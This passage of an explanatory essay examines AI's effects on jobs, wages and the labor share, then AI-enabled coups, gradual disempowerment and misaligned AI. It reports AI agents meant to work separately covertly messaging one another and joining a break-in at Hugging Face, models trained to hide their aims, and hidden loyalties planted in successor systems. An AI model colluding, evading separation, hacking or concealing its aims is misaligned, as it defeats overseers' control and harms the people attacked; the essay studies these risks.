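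The main evidence that AI caused the decline is that chatbots spread at the same time. But the decline began in rich countries, where companies can also save money by moving calls abroad or sending customers to an app, neither of which requires a language model.

Call centers in poorer countries may be gaining from AI. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. The industry's association says its firms added about 60,000 workers that year. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is "fueling" the expansion (quoted in Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*).

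These reports don't necessarily contradict Revelio Labs. The Philippine figures include other outsourced work, such as data processing. And if AI helps a worker in Manila handle calls that used to go to Ohio, jobs could grow in the Philippines while the world total falls. Revelio Labs also found that in middle-income countries, half of the call center workers who leave go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Much the same happened to American telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s.

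### Is the labor share falling?

Economists disagree about the size of the US labor share, which should be falling if AI were already shifting income from workers to the owners of machines. The record low of 53.8% that Rogelberg reported in an earlier article seems to fit, but other economists still put the share at about 60%. The estimates differ because they depend on several choices about what to count.

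One choice is how to count the income of people who work for themselves. If a plumber with her own van and tools earns $80,000, some of that is pay for her work and some is a return on her equipment, and statisticians have to guess how to divide it. Another choice is how to count software. Suppose a company has $100 left after paying for its materials, and it pays $60 in wages and $10 for software. If the software counts as a running cost, like paper, the company has produced $90 of income and the labor share is 67%. If it counts as an investment, like a building, the company has produced $100 and the share is 60%. American statisticians began counting software as an investment in 1999 and did the same for research spending in 2013. As companies spend more on software and research, this method shows a larger fall in the labor share even if workers' pay hasn't changed. This is why Imas could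 tell Patel that the fall disappears under the old rules.

Neither method is simply wrong. Software lasts for years and earns money for its owner, but it also wears out quickly, and money spent on replacing it doesn't make anyone richer. Labor's share of income is higher in measures that exclude replacement costs.

The labor share currently provides little evidence about AI's effects. Any long decline began well before ChatGPT, and measures of it differ by more than the effect economists would expect from AI so far.

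### Why high test scores can go with small effects

AI can do very well in tests and still change the economy slowly, because its effect depends on several fractions multiplied together. A rough formula for the time an economy saves is

time saved = share of work AI can help with × how often people use it × time saved per use

If AI can help with half of all work, people use it for 30% of that, and it saves them 20% of the time on those tasks, the total saving is 3% of working time. A better model might raise the time saved on those tasks from 20% to 40%, but the total saving would still be only 6%.

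Adoption is one limit on how much chatbots affect the labor market. At Danish workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training, only about 7% of workers used a chatbot daily, and even at workplaces with all three, 28% did.

A lot of work is also out of AI's reach. About 38% of American workers are in occupations outside knowledge work, such as construction, and even office jobs include tasks that AI can't do. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, compares that job with his earlier one as a junior member of the council's staff. In the 1990s, he analyzed data and wrote memos and speeches for its chair, Joseph Stiglitz. Furman thinks today's AI could do 95% of that junior job if senior economists directed it. It couldn't do his later job as chair, which consisted mostly of meetings, speeches and briefing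 the president, even though he doesn't think he was any cleverer by then.

Furman estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did under him. He offers no data for this judgment, and many of his former colleagues disagreed with it. But if he is even roughly right, the small effects so far partly reflect how slowly organizations change, and employment could fall a good deal without further progress in AI.

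### Whether AI agents can work together

A third explanation for the small effects is that tests measure one AI at a time, while most valuable work comes from organizations. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) build an economic model of this idea in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind working paper. They separate competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination, which determines how well a group works as it grows.

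In their example, each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer scores the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which falls sharply if either score is low. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would have a competence of 3, so it would beat each person in an individual test but lose to the team.

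Coordination decides how large a firm can usefully become. Output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where L is the firm's competence, m is the number of workers and c is their average coordination. The second term rises with size because a bigger firm can divide its work more finely. If c is below 1, the third term falls with size, because people spend more time in meetings and details get lost as work passes from one person to another. Output per worker is highest when

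m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

For coders and writers, c is 0.75 and the best firm size is 6 people. The best size rises to about 16 people when c is 0.9 and 174 when c is 0.99. Once c reaches 1, a bigger firm is always more productive.

Two of the 14 people in the example are coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help the others work together. If AI matches the average person on both competence and coordination, all 14 keep their jobs, but the specialists' wage falls from 4.15 to 2.90 because firms can run as many copies of the AI as they like, which makes output cheaper. If AI then becomes better than everyone at the tasks but no better at coordination, the specialists earn 0.39, while the coordinators earn 0.48 by working with AI. If AI's coordination rises above 1 instead, a single giant AI firm takes over the largest market, and some of the human coordinators lose their jobs.

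Imas and colleagues think today's AI is still poor at coordination. They cite a 2025 study in which multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and a remark by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. They also cite a July 2026 test in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be working separately found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This evidence is less convincing because the agents did coordinate, even though the result was bad for whoever ran the test. The agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are another counterexample, at least for work that a computer can check.

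The model also seems to get the order of events wrong. Imas writes in a post about the project that AI will probably affect wages before employment. American payroll data show the opposite so far, with fewer young people in exposed jobs and little change in base pay, although base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, so some of the adjustment may be hidden. The mismatch is probably partly because the model's main example lets wages fall a long way before anyone stops working, while most firms don't cut salaries that easily. When Imas and his co-authors raise the lowest wage people will accept from 0.25 to 1, a small improvement in AI's coordination can take the specialists from full employment to none, because AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones.

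### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in September 2026, presents a quantitative model of how AI might change the American economy. The model treats the economy as a very large number of tasks. Users choose how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people adopt it, how much it helps, how often it replaces a person instead of assisting one, and how many new tasks it creates for people. In the model, only knowledge workers, about 62% of the workforce, compete directly with AI. Those who lose their jobs must spend time looking for new ones, mostly outside knowledge work.

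Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives results for three scenarios. The table's last two columns can be calculated from the others, assuming the labor share would have been 60% without AI.

| Scenario for 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Labor share | Workers' total income | Capital owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 59.4% | +0.6% | +3% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 56.1% | +1.3% | +19% |
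| Extreme | +32.4% | 45.2% | about the same | +81% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's knowledge work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year, but workers as a group gain nothing. Nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed, and wages in knowledge work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other workers earn 34% more. In all three scenarios, owners of capital receive most of the extra income, partly because 2030 is so soon. AI makes machines more valuable, and in the model it takes more than a few years to build enough of them to bring their price back down.

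The model leaves out advanced robots, which matters most for electricians and nurses. Their wages rise in the extreme scenario because knowledge work becomes cheap and physical work doesn't. With capable robots, they might face the same competition as everyone else, and Korinek and his co-authors stop at 2030 largely for this reason. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, political conflict, financial crises and the possibility that people who lose their jobs stop spending, which puts others out of work. It assumes that displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of the new one, which is optimistic for a 50-year-old accountant who retrains as an electrician. The model may also understate growth, because it includes only a weak form of the feedback in which AI speeds up research and the research then improves AI.

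The three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so the steady employment figures of 2026 are to be expected under any of them, including the extreme one. The labor share doesn't yet help distinguish them either. In the modest scenario it falls by only 0.6 percentage points by 2030, about a tenth of the difference between the two current figures for the United States.

### What people expect

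For the same project, Korinek and his co-authors surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI will be able to do each of eight increasingly difficult mental tasks, how widely people will use it, how much more productive it will make them, whether it will mostly replace or assist workers, and how long someone who loses a job will take to find another. The researchers put the typical answers into their model, which gave a 2030 GDP about 10% higher than without AI and an unemployment rate of around 5%. About one respondent in ten had views that fit the extreme scenario. The survey is good evidence of what Americans think AI will be able to do, but respondents did not have to predict GDP, so the economic forecast depends as much on the model as on their answers.

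The Forecasting Research Institute asked a more demanding question: when will AI outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation? It surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming it happens this century. They answered in April and May, before the mathematical results of the autumn. AI that met this standard would still fall short of AGI, since it might be unable to do a plumber's work.

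Economists disagree just as widely about how much AI will raise productivity. Daron Acemoglu expects it to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 0.7% after ten years. Forecasts from banks and consulting firms in 2023 were often around 1.5 points a year, or 16% after ten years. The two sets of forecasts are based on slightly different measures of productivity, but that explains little of the gap. The forecasters disagree mostly about how much work AI will be able to do cheaply and how soon firms will use it for that work.

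Economists who commented on a draft of the scenario model disagreed about its range of scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. A few doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. For example, if AI makes bookkeeping much cheaper, small shops that never had an accountant might start to hire one for a few hours a month.

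Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the best-known pessimist. In 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. His prediction is close to the most extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists modeled, in which unemployed knowledge workers alone would make up roughly a tenth of the workforce.

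## Lost jobs and concentrated power when AI does what its principals want

Unemployment of 20% would be a disaster by any ordinary standard. The last claim in the chain is that it would still be the lesser problem, because an AI able to do whatever its principals want raises larger questions. To test this claim, suppose that AGI arrives and always obeys the people in charge of it. (AI that disobeys is a different danger.)

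### Why lost wages could be the easier problem

An economy in which machines do all the work could probably afford to support everyone. In the invented economy of 100 people and 10,000 units of compute, each accountant's wage fell from 5 to 1 once machines could do accounting, and the compute owners' total income rose from 500 to 2,500. A 16% tax on that income would give each worker 4, bringing them back to 5. The owners would keep 2,100, more than four times their original income.

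Real figures give a similar result. American output is roughly $90,000 per person a year. If it doubled and capital earned 95% of it, a 25% tax on capital's earnings would pay every American, children included, about $43,000 a year. The true burden of the tax would be heavier than 25%, because some of those earnings have to replace worn-out machines. On this view, the problem of lost wages is how to share income. Anthropic (2026) agrees in its *Economic Policy Framework* that the central challenge is to share the gains widely rather than to stimulate growth.

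Paying people who don't work also has a precedent. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to groups whose labor isn't considered very valuable, especially the elderly. They see no law of nature that would stop these transfers from continuing indefinitely.

The argument works best inside a country that has the machines. If an AI owned in California takes over the work of a call center in Manila, the Philippine government can't easily tax the owner. In slides for a 2026 presentation at the Bank of England, Korinek calls the challenge "most severe for global income distribution".

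The best argument for treating job displacement as secondary is that lost political power is harder to make up for. People who lose their jobs in a working democracy can still vote for the 16% tax, but under a dictator even people with jobs can't vote for anything that matters. An AI that can do all work can also do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and if it obeys every order, whoever gives the orders no longer has to persuade anyone.

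### How a few people could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that did not exist when they wrote, which would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers.

Their argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy going. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of exposing the plot. The chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Real soldiers influence one another, so their choices aren't independent and the plot's true odds are better than that. But a plotter with 1,000 obedient robots doesn't face this risk.

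Leaders could then get AI systems that are loyal to them personally. In one of the report's scenarios, a military facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then follow some illegal orders, including ones that could help a coup, even if nobody was planning one when they were built.

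Even if buyers insist on AI that puts the law first, the AI they get could be secretly loyal to someone else. The head of an AI company might replace researchers with obedient AI systems and tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass it to the next, until the military bought a system that had it. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be hard to insert into a major system unnoticed. They worry that few people will be left to notice once AI does the research.

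A third danger is that a few executives or officials might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. Even without an automated army, they could use it to design weapons in secret or hack other people's robots. They wouldn't need to match their country's whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. They could also use the AI for slower methods, such as spreading propaganda and finding loopholes in a constitution.

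After the coup, the widespread replacement of workers by AI would help the new ruler stay in power. Strikes and civil disobedience have brought down governments because the economy stops when people stay at home, but an economy run by AI would keep going. The ruler could also replace the supporters who helped with the coup with AI.

This argument is strongest where one person controls an AI that nobody else can match. If several companies have similar systems, a rival's AI might find the hidden loyalty or fend off the hacking. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and to share their capabilities with several independent parties. They think such measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work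 starts early enough.

They also want AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. So one of the main protections is an AI that doesn't do whatever its principals want. Such an AI will be hard to build, because in a constitutional crisis courts and officials may disagree about what the law is, and generals may not trust a machine to decide. But without some ability to refuse, a robot soldier would help with a coup if ordered to, just as the AI accountant would falsify the books on request.

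Replacing soldiers with AI would barely change employment figures. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, less than 1% of its workforce. A government could replace all of them while almost everyone else still had a job, which would make a coup possible in an economy close to full employment. Concentrated power is therefore partly a separate problem from mass job loss, and it could come first.

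### Whether people keep power because others need them

At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as calling superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. People online made fun of Blumenthal, but jesswhittles argues in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that the two threats may be more closely related than they sound, because if AI replaced almost all human work, people might have very little control over the resources they need to survive.

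The idea is that people have often gained power by being useful. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives an ancient example. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and held power. Once smiths could work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Industry may have had a similar effect. Trammell and Ho mention that it made literate city workers valuable, and that literacy and crowded cities also made it easier for large groups to strike. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that advanced economies built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution.

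According to *The Intelligence Curse*, governments and companies have two reasons to care about ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. Labor-replacing AI removes the first reason and weakens the second. To illustrate the first, Drago and Laine say that Silicon Valley companies did their programmers' laundry because they needed their work, and will stop once they no longer need it.

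For a government that cares only about revenue, educating someone pays if

t × ΔW > E

Here E is the cost of the education, ΔW is how much it raises the person's lifetime earnings and t is the tax rate. If the education costs $150,000 and raises earnings by $600,000, a 30% tax brings in $180,000, which is more than the government spent. If competition from AI cuts the rise in earnings to $100,000, the tax brings in only $30,000. Drago and Laine therefore aren't reassured by the idea that parents will always want human teachers, since nobody with money will have a reason to pay for the schools.

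The obvious objection to this argument is that governments already spend a great deal on people who will never repay it in taxes, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote, so the second reason still covers them. The argument then depends on whether people can still vote a government out when it no longer needs them, which they can do only if the people with weapons accept the result. If machines that obey the president replace those people, the danger is the same one that Forethought describes.

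Carvalho thinks the power to strike could even pass from workers to AI companies. If most of an economy ran on a few companies' AI, those companies could cut off a country or firm they disliked, much as workers used to shut down a factory. He also thinks elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, once they no longer depended on workers. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

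*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a coup, a villain or a disobedient AI. People influence large institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because firms, armies and governments can't function without human cooperation. As AI replaces people, the indirect influence disappears and the open influence weakens. In the invented economy, for instance, wages fall to about 4% of income, so people who live on wages steer only about 4% of production by what they buy.

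Each loss can also speed up the others. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has more reason to listen to them than to voters, and the companies can spend their profits on lobbying for more automation. Popular culture, increasingly written by AI, may make this seem normal. Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live very well but decide little, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. jesswhittles quotes their warning that an economy geared to AI might neglect the supply chains and infrastructure that people need to stay alive.

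It isn't obvious why the owners of AI would let this happen, since they are human and have the same basic needs as everyone else. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that competition would push them into it. An owner who insists on understanding every decision will lose to one who leaves decisions to a faster AI, so even owners may end up only nominally in charge. That seems plausible for firms in a tight race, but much less so for a monopoly or a government with no serious rival, which could accept slower decisions.

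Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts like Kulveit's include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people react to what they expect. Customers who think a sound bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may strike, vote for limits or break machines long before it does.

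This is a fair criticism, and it makes the timing important. Workers can stop an economy by striking while it still needs them, but not once machines can do everything. The British handloom weavers are a warning, because they had little power to resist when their pay collapsed. But resistance may also end badly. A frightened government might respond to unrest by automating the police sooner, and Jedlička himself expects social conflict to be among the most serious disruptions.

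### Countries that live off oil

Some governments already depend less on their people's work because they live off oil or minerals. Researchers call the harm that seems to follow the "resource curse." Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* summarizes the usual claims: oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic, have weak institutions, suffer civil conflict and grow slowly.

The evidence for these claims varies. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the political research, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. It also linked petroleum to the outbreak of violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries under certain conditions. *Using Natural Resources for Development* (Venables, 2016) reports that growth has generally been lower in resource-rich developing countries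 than in others. Resource-rich countries grew faster in the 2000s, when commodity prices were rising, but growth per person was about the same in both groups. *The Resource Curse*, the introduction to a collection of studies, calls the overall evidence "often contradictory" and stresses that any curse depends on local conditions.

It is hard to show that oil causes bad government. Suppose two countries each earn $10 billion a year from oil. The first is well governed and earns another $90 billion from other industries, while the second is corrupt and earns only another $10 billion. Oil makes up 10% of the first economy and 50% of the second, so a study that compares these shares will link oil to worse government, even though in this example the bad government came first and oil did no harm. Studies that follow a country before and after it finds oil avoid some of this problem. According to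 *The Intelligence Curse*, one such study, by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), found that most countries became less democratic after a discovery, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. These comparisons are still imperfect, because companies may look harder for oil in some kinds of country than in others.

Slow growth is also weak evidence for the theory that rulers neglect people they don't need, because oil can slow growth in other ways. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) discusses one of them, Dutch disease. Oil exports push up the value of a country's currency, which makes its other exports too expensive to sell abroad. Factories close even if the government means well. The findings on corruption and lasting dictatorships are more relevant to the theory.

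Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had been under a single autocrat since that decade. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's small circle kept the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as the Sultan of Oman did.

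If Eibl and Hertog are right, people who aren't economically useful can still get a share of the wealth, but only if they have some other kind of power. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. They also point out that a ruler who gives people welfare out of fear can take it back once the fear is gone.

Norway is the standard example of a country that avoided the resource curse. Its national oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden explains that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, a working legal system and media that monitored both. This fits the wider evidence. *It's the rents, stupid!* traces the curse to patronage and the scramble for resource money, and argues that institutions that enforce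 impartial treatment can limit both. Most countries at the frontier of AI other than China are also democracies, so their starting point is closer to Norway's than to Equatorial Guinea's.

But Norway still needs its people. At a yearly return of 3%, the fund would pay each Norwegian about $9,000 a year, which is far too little to live on, so most adults still work and pay taxes. Oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue. The soldiers and police are also Norwegians, and could refuse an illegal order. Even the worst oil states need human guards and officials, which restrains their rulers in a way that AI could end. On the other hand, AI could make a country so much richer than oil does that its rulers could keep everyone comfortable at very little cost to themselves. The oil states are therefore good evidence that strong institutions can share unearned wealth, but we can't infer much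 from them about whether those institutions would survive AGI.

### What the proposed remedies do for income and for power

A policy can do a great deal for people's income and almost nothing for their power. Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, published by the DeepMind Institute, and judge agency and democratic empowerment separately from welfare and resilience. They also consider how feasible each policy is and whether it would hold up in different scenarios. Google DeepMind set up the institute to study what comes after AGI, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported its public launch in September.

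The distinction matters for one of the best-known ideas, the negative income tax. A related DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, recommends it as the anchor of a strategy that governments could phase in as disruption grows. (The paper assessed 24 measures with an automated method that used several AI agents, so its rankings are judgments, not measured effects.) Under a negative income tax, a person with earnings W receives

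payment = G − r × W

If the guaranteed amount G is $20,000 and the rate r is 40%, someone with no earnings gets $20,000 and someone who earns $30,000 gets $8,000. The payment reaches zero at $50,000, and people who earn more than that pay tax. The payment rises automatically when wages fall, so it protects income well. But it gives people no new power, because next year's government can lower G.

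Trammell and Ho rank several other proposals by how much control they give citizens over the machines that produce the income.

| Policy | What people receive | Control over the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Only through voting for governments that tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from capital that the state owns | The state also has a say as a shareholder, even if a company moves abroad |
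| Universal basic capital | Income from shares of their own | People vote their own shares |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Income from machines of their own | People can also shut their machines down |

The differences in the second column needn't be large, since all four policies could pay the same amount, depending on how much the government put into them. The policies differ mainly in the third column. Trammell and Ho include the kill switch to show what control over capital would look like if taken to its limit, and they admit that installing devices to destroy vital equipment would carry immense risks. They compare it to a strike, since an owner could switch off a machine much as workers withhold their labor.

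A large public fund with an active, democratic government might control companies better than millions of small shareholders who never vote. Private shares have value only while courts and police enforce the owner's rights. If one person commanded an army and police force of robots, that person could cancel every citizen's shares as easily as a basic income. Spreading ownership makes it harder for anyone to reach that position, but it can't replace safeguards against coups.

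Anthropic's proposals are mostly about income. Before serious job losses begin, its framework would expand investment accounts for every American, partly funded with shares in AI companies. The accounts have to start early because they grow slowly. At 7% a year, $1,000 takes about 34 years to become $10,000. If unemployment reached around 10%, Anthropic would also support extending unemployment benefits and rules to slow displacement, as long as the rules applied to every firm. Anthropic sells the AI that would displace workers, so it has an interest in which rules governments choose.

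The framework uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger, though it would also watch wages and the labor share. That makes sense for income support, but it would give poor warning of concentrated power, because an army can automate while unemployment is 4%. A better measure would be how many people a leader needs to persuade before the state can use force.

jesswhittles suggests a more direct remedy, which is to keep people in certain jobs because of the power those jobs carry. From the point of view of income, a police officer's job matters no more than an accountant's. From the point of view of power, it matters a great deal more, because the officer can refuse to arrest an opposition leader. A country might therefore let machines take over the bookkeeping and still require human officers to approve arrests. Such a rule would protect few jobs and could cost lives if the machines were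 better at the work. It would also fail if the ruler chose the officers for their obedience.

### In what sense lost jobs are secondary

Lost income matters less than who controls AI, because whoever controls it decides whether anyone replaces that income. Voters who can still remove their government can use taxes, public funds and shares to make up for lost wages, and a rich enough economy could do so without much sacrifice. If they can't remove it, the ruler may withdraw even the best-designed basic income. But a laid-off accountant with no savings needs help well before anyone knows whether a coup will happen.

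People lose bargaining power when they can no longer refuse work that others depend on, and with it one of the ways they have kept rulers and owners in check. This loss is part of the problem of concentrated power, so it can't be ranked as less important. But it depends more on which jobs disappear than on how many. A country that automated only its army and police could lose its democracy even though almost all of its office workers kept their jobs. Democracy could survive the automation of most offices if institutions were strong and soldiers, human or artificial, still refused illegal orders.

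## Lost jobs and loss of control when AI does not do what its principals want

An AI that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legal one, or carry it out in a way that nobody wanted. Researchers call an AI misaligned if its aims differ from those of its principals, or of people in general. Having aims here only means acting consistently toward some result. A misaligned AGI might not obey anyone, which is a danger in addition to the risk that the wrong people give the orders.

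### Grace's argument that the two dangers are one

People usually treat unemployment and human extinction as separate risks of AI. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that they are basically one issue and will probably arrive together. Her case for extinction has three steps:

1. People will build AI that can do everything better than humans.
2. They will turn it into agents that act independently and do what they want.
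3. They will fail to make those agents want the right things.

People get what they want by earning wages, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Grace argues that more capable agents with other aims would beat them at all of these. She considers the best-known scenario, in which one brilliant AI deliberately kills everyone, an extreme case of this much more ordinary process. If people lost only their wages, she thinks that would be terrible but probably not fatal to humanity. But she finds it implausible that people no longer worth hiring would still do well at political strategy and persuasion.

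People could lose control gradually through investment. Suppose the law lets AIs own property, and they start with 1% of the world's wealth. If their investments grow by 15% a year and people's grow by 5%, the AIs will own half of the world's wealth after about 50 years, without breaking any law. People will then be 11 times richer than at the start, so in this example they lose influence but still live comfortably. They would be in danger only if the AIs used their wealth to outbid people for land and food, or to change the rules.

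Only the first of Grace's steps is about ability. It requires AI to be better than people at everything, which is slightly more than AGI, since an AI could do all valuable work without meeting that standard. The third step is misalignment. Her two dangers depend on different combinations of the steps.

| What people could lose | Does it take AGI? | Does it take misaligned aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Some jobs | No | No |
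| Nearly all paid work | Yes, along with cheap compute | No |
| Most wealth and political influence, to the AIs themselves | AGI or something close to it | Yes |
| Their lives, in an attack the AI chose to make | Not necessarily, if it is good enough at weapons or hacking | Yes |

The move from "unemployable" to "powerless" therefore depends on the third step more than Grace's comparison of skills suggests. Someone who is bad at politics can take advice, and an obedient AI would be an excellent adviser. A vote also counts the same however clever the voter is. Grace accepts much of this. She writes that unemployment could come without extinction if AI cared about people in the right way, and that extinction could come without unemployment if a very competent AI decided on it. Her claim is about the likely cases in between, where AI outmatches people and their AI advisers don't really act in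 their interests.

### Trading partners and enemies

On a stronger view, unemployment is the main danger of AI and causes the others. This view applies the reasoning of *The Intelligence Curse* to AI itself instead of to governments and companies. If people stayed competitive at most tasks, even an AI that didn't care about them would have a reason to keep them alive, so that it could trade with them or, at worst, enslave them. It would lose that reason once their work became worthless. Aligning AI wouldn't fully solve the problem, because somebody would still have to decide what kind of life AI should preserve for people whose skills no longer matter.

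Comparative advantage explains why a stronger party might still buy your work, but not why a hostile one would pay for your land when it could seize it. Most wars are not about unemployment, and people with good jobs have lost their homes in them.

In the earlier example based on Salib and Goldstein's proposal, the AI kept the peace because trade was worth 60 to it and an attack only 50. People's work makes trade more valuable to the AI, but owning more of what it wants also makes them more rewarding to attack. If they owned three times as much of it, an attack would be worth 150, and their work would have to bring the AI 7.5 a year instead of 3 to keep the peace. So people could be fully employed and still have good reason to fear an attack.

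A powerful AI might not respect property, because many owners would refuse to sell things it badly wanted, and because it could do far more with the Earth's resources if it didn't have to keep the planet habitable. On the other hand, AIs may want secure property among themselves, and a society able to make AI respect property could probably also make it respect laws against killing and laws that support the poor. But enforcement would soon depend on AI too, since human police couldn't keep up with AI criminals. If AIs became citizens and outnumbered people, they could also change the law, for example by voting for a 100% wealth tax.

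Lost jobs and loss of control are different kinds of danger, even though the same advance in AI ability could bring both. A basic income can replace lost wages, but it can't stop an AI from taking over the bank accounts it is paid into.

### What extinction would require

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers wrote in Noema magazine in 2023 that extinction by a rogue AI is possible but very unlikely. They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Scientists think the spread of plants helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, and many of the animals that died out were presumably more intelligent than plants. When one species destroys another, it does so by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment.

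AI still depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent AI would have as much reason to preserve people as people have to preserve the plants that make oxygen. Killing everyone would make sense for it only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the construction of data centers. It could kill on a large scale only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, which governments would first have to automate. People could notice the danger and step in at each of these stages. Richards and colleagues conclude that the risk of extinction from AI shouldn't be a global priority, but that AI's effects on workers, surveillance and manipulation need attention now.

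The skeptics' requirements for extinction include an economy in which machines mine the ore, build the chips and run the power stations. Such an economy would very nearly have AGI, so by their account the conditions for extinction and for mass unemployment largely coincide. The checkpoints would then appear in employment records, as miners, truck drivers and electricians lost their jobs.

It is less clear that anyone would stop at a checkpoint, because each of these steps saves somebody money and none looks fatal on its own. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, adds that AI systems are more likely to gather the resources to disempower people if firms have already given the systems crucial roles in the economy. An AI that still needed people could also cooperate until it stopped needing them, so its dependence today is weak evidence about its behavior later.

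Richards and colleagues also compare the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell outweighs everything else. The comparison is a fair objection to anyone who multiplies an infinite loss by a negligible probability, but it has little force against people who put the risk at 5% or 10%, and it can't show that their estimates are wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader skeptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms have to reorganize before they can use a new technology well. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, arguing that even a very capable system can do only what its access allows. Firms can limit that access, monitor what the system does and audit the results, as they already do with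 machinery and staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

The low use of chatbots at many Danish workplaces fits the first part of this view. The autumn's mathematical proofs don't count against it much, because they show fast invention rather than fast adoption. A better objection is that the most dangerous uses may need very little adoption, since an AI company can hand its own research to AI without waiting for hospitals and law firms to start using it. The second part of the view depends on whether firms can control the agents they have, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about that.

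### How reliably current AI does what it is asked

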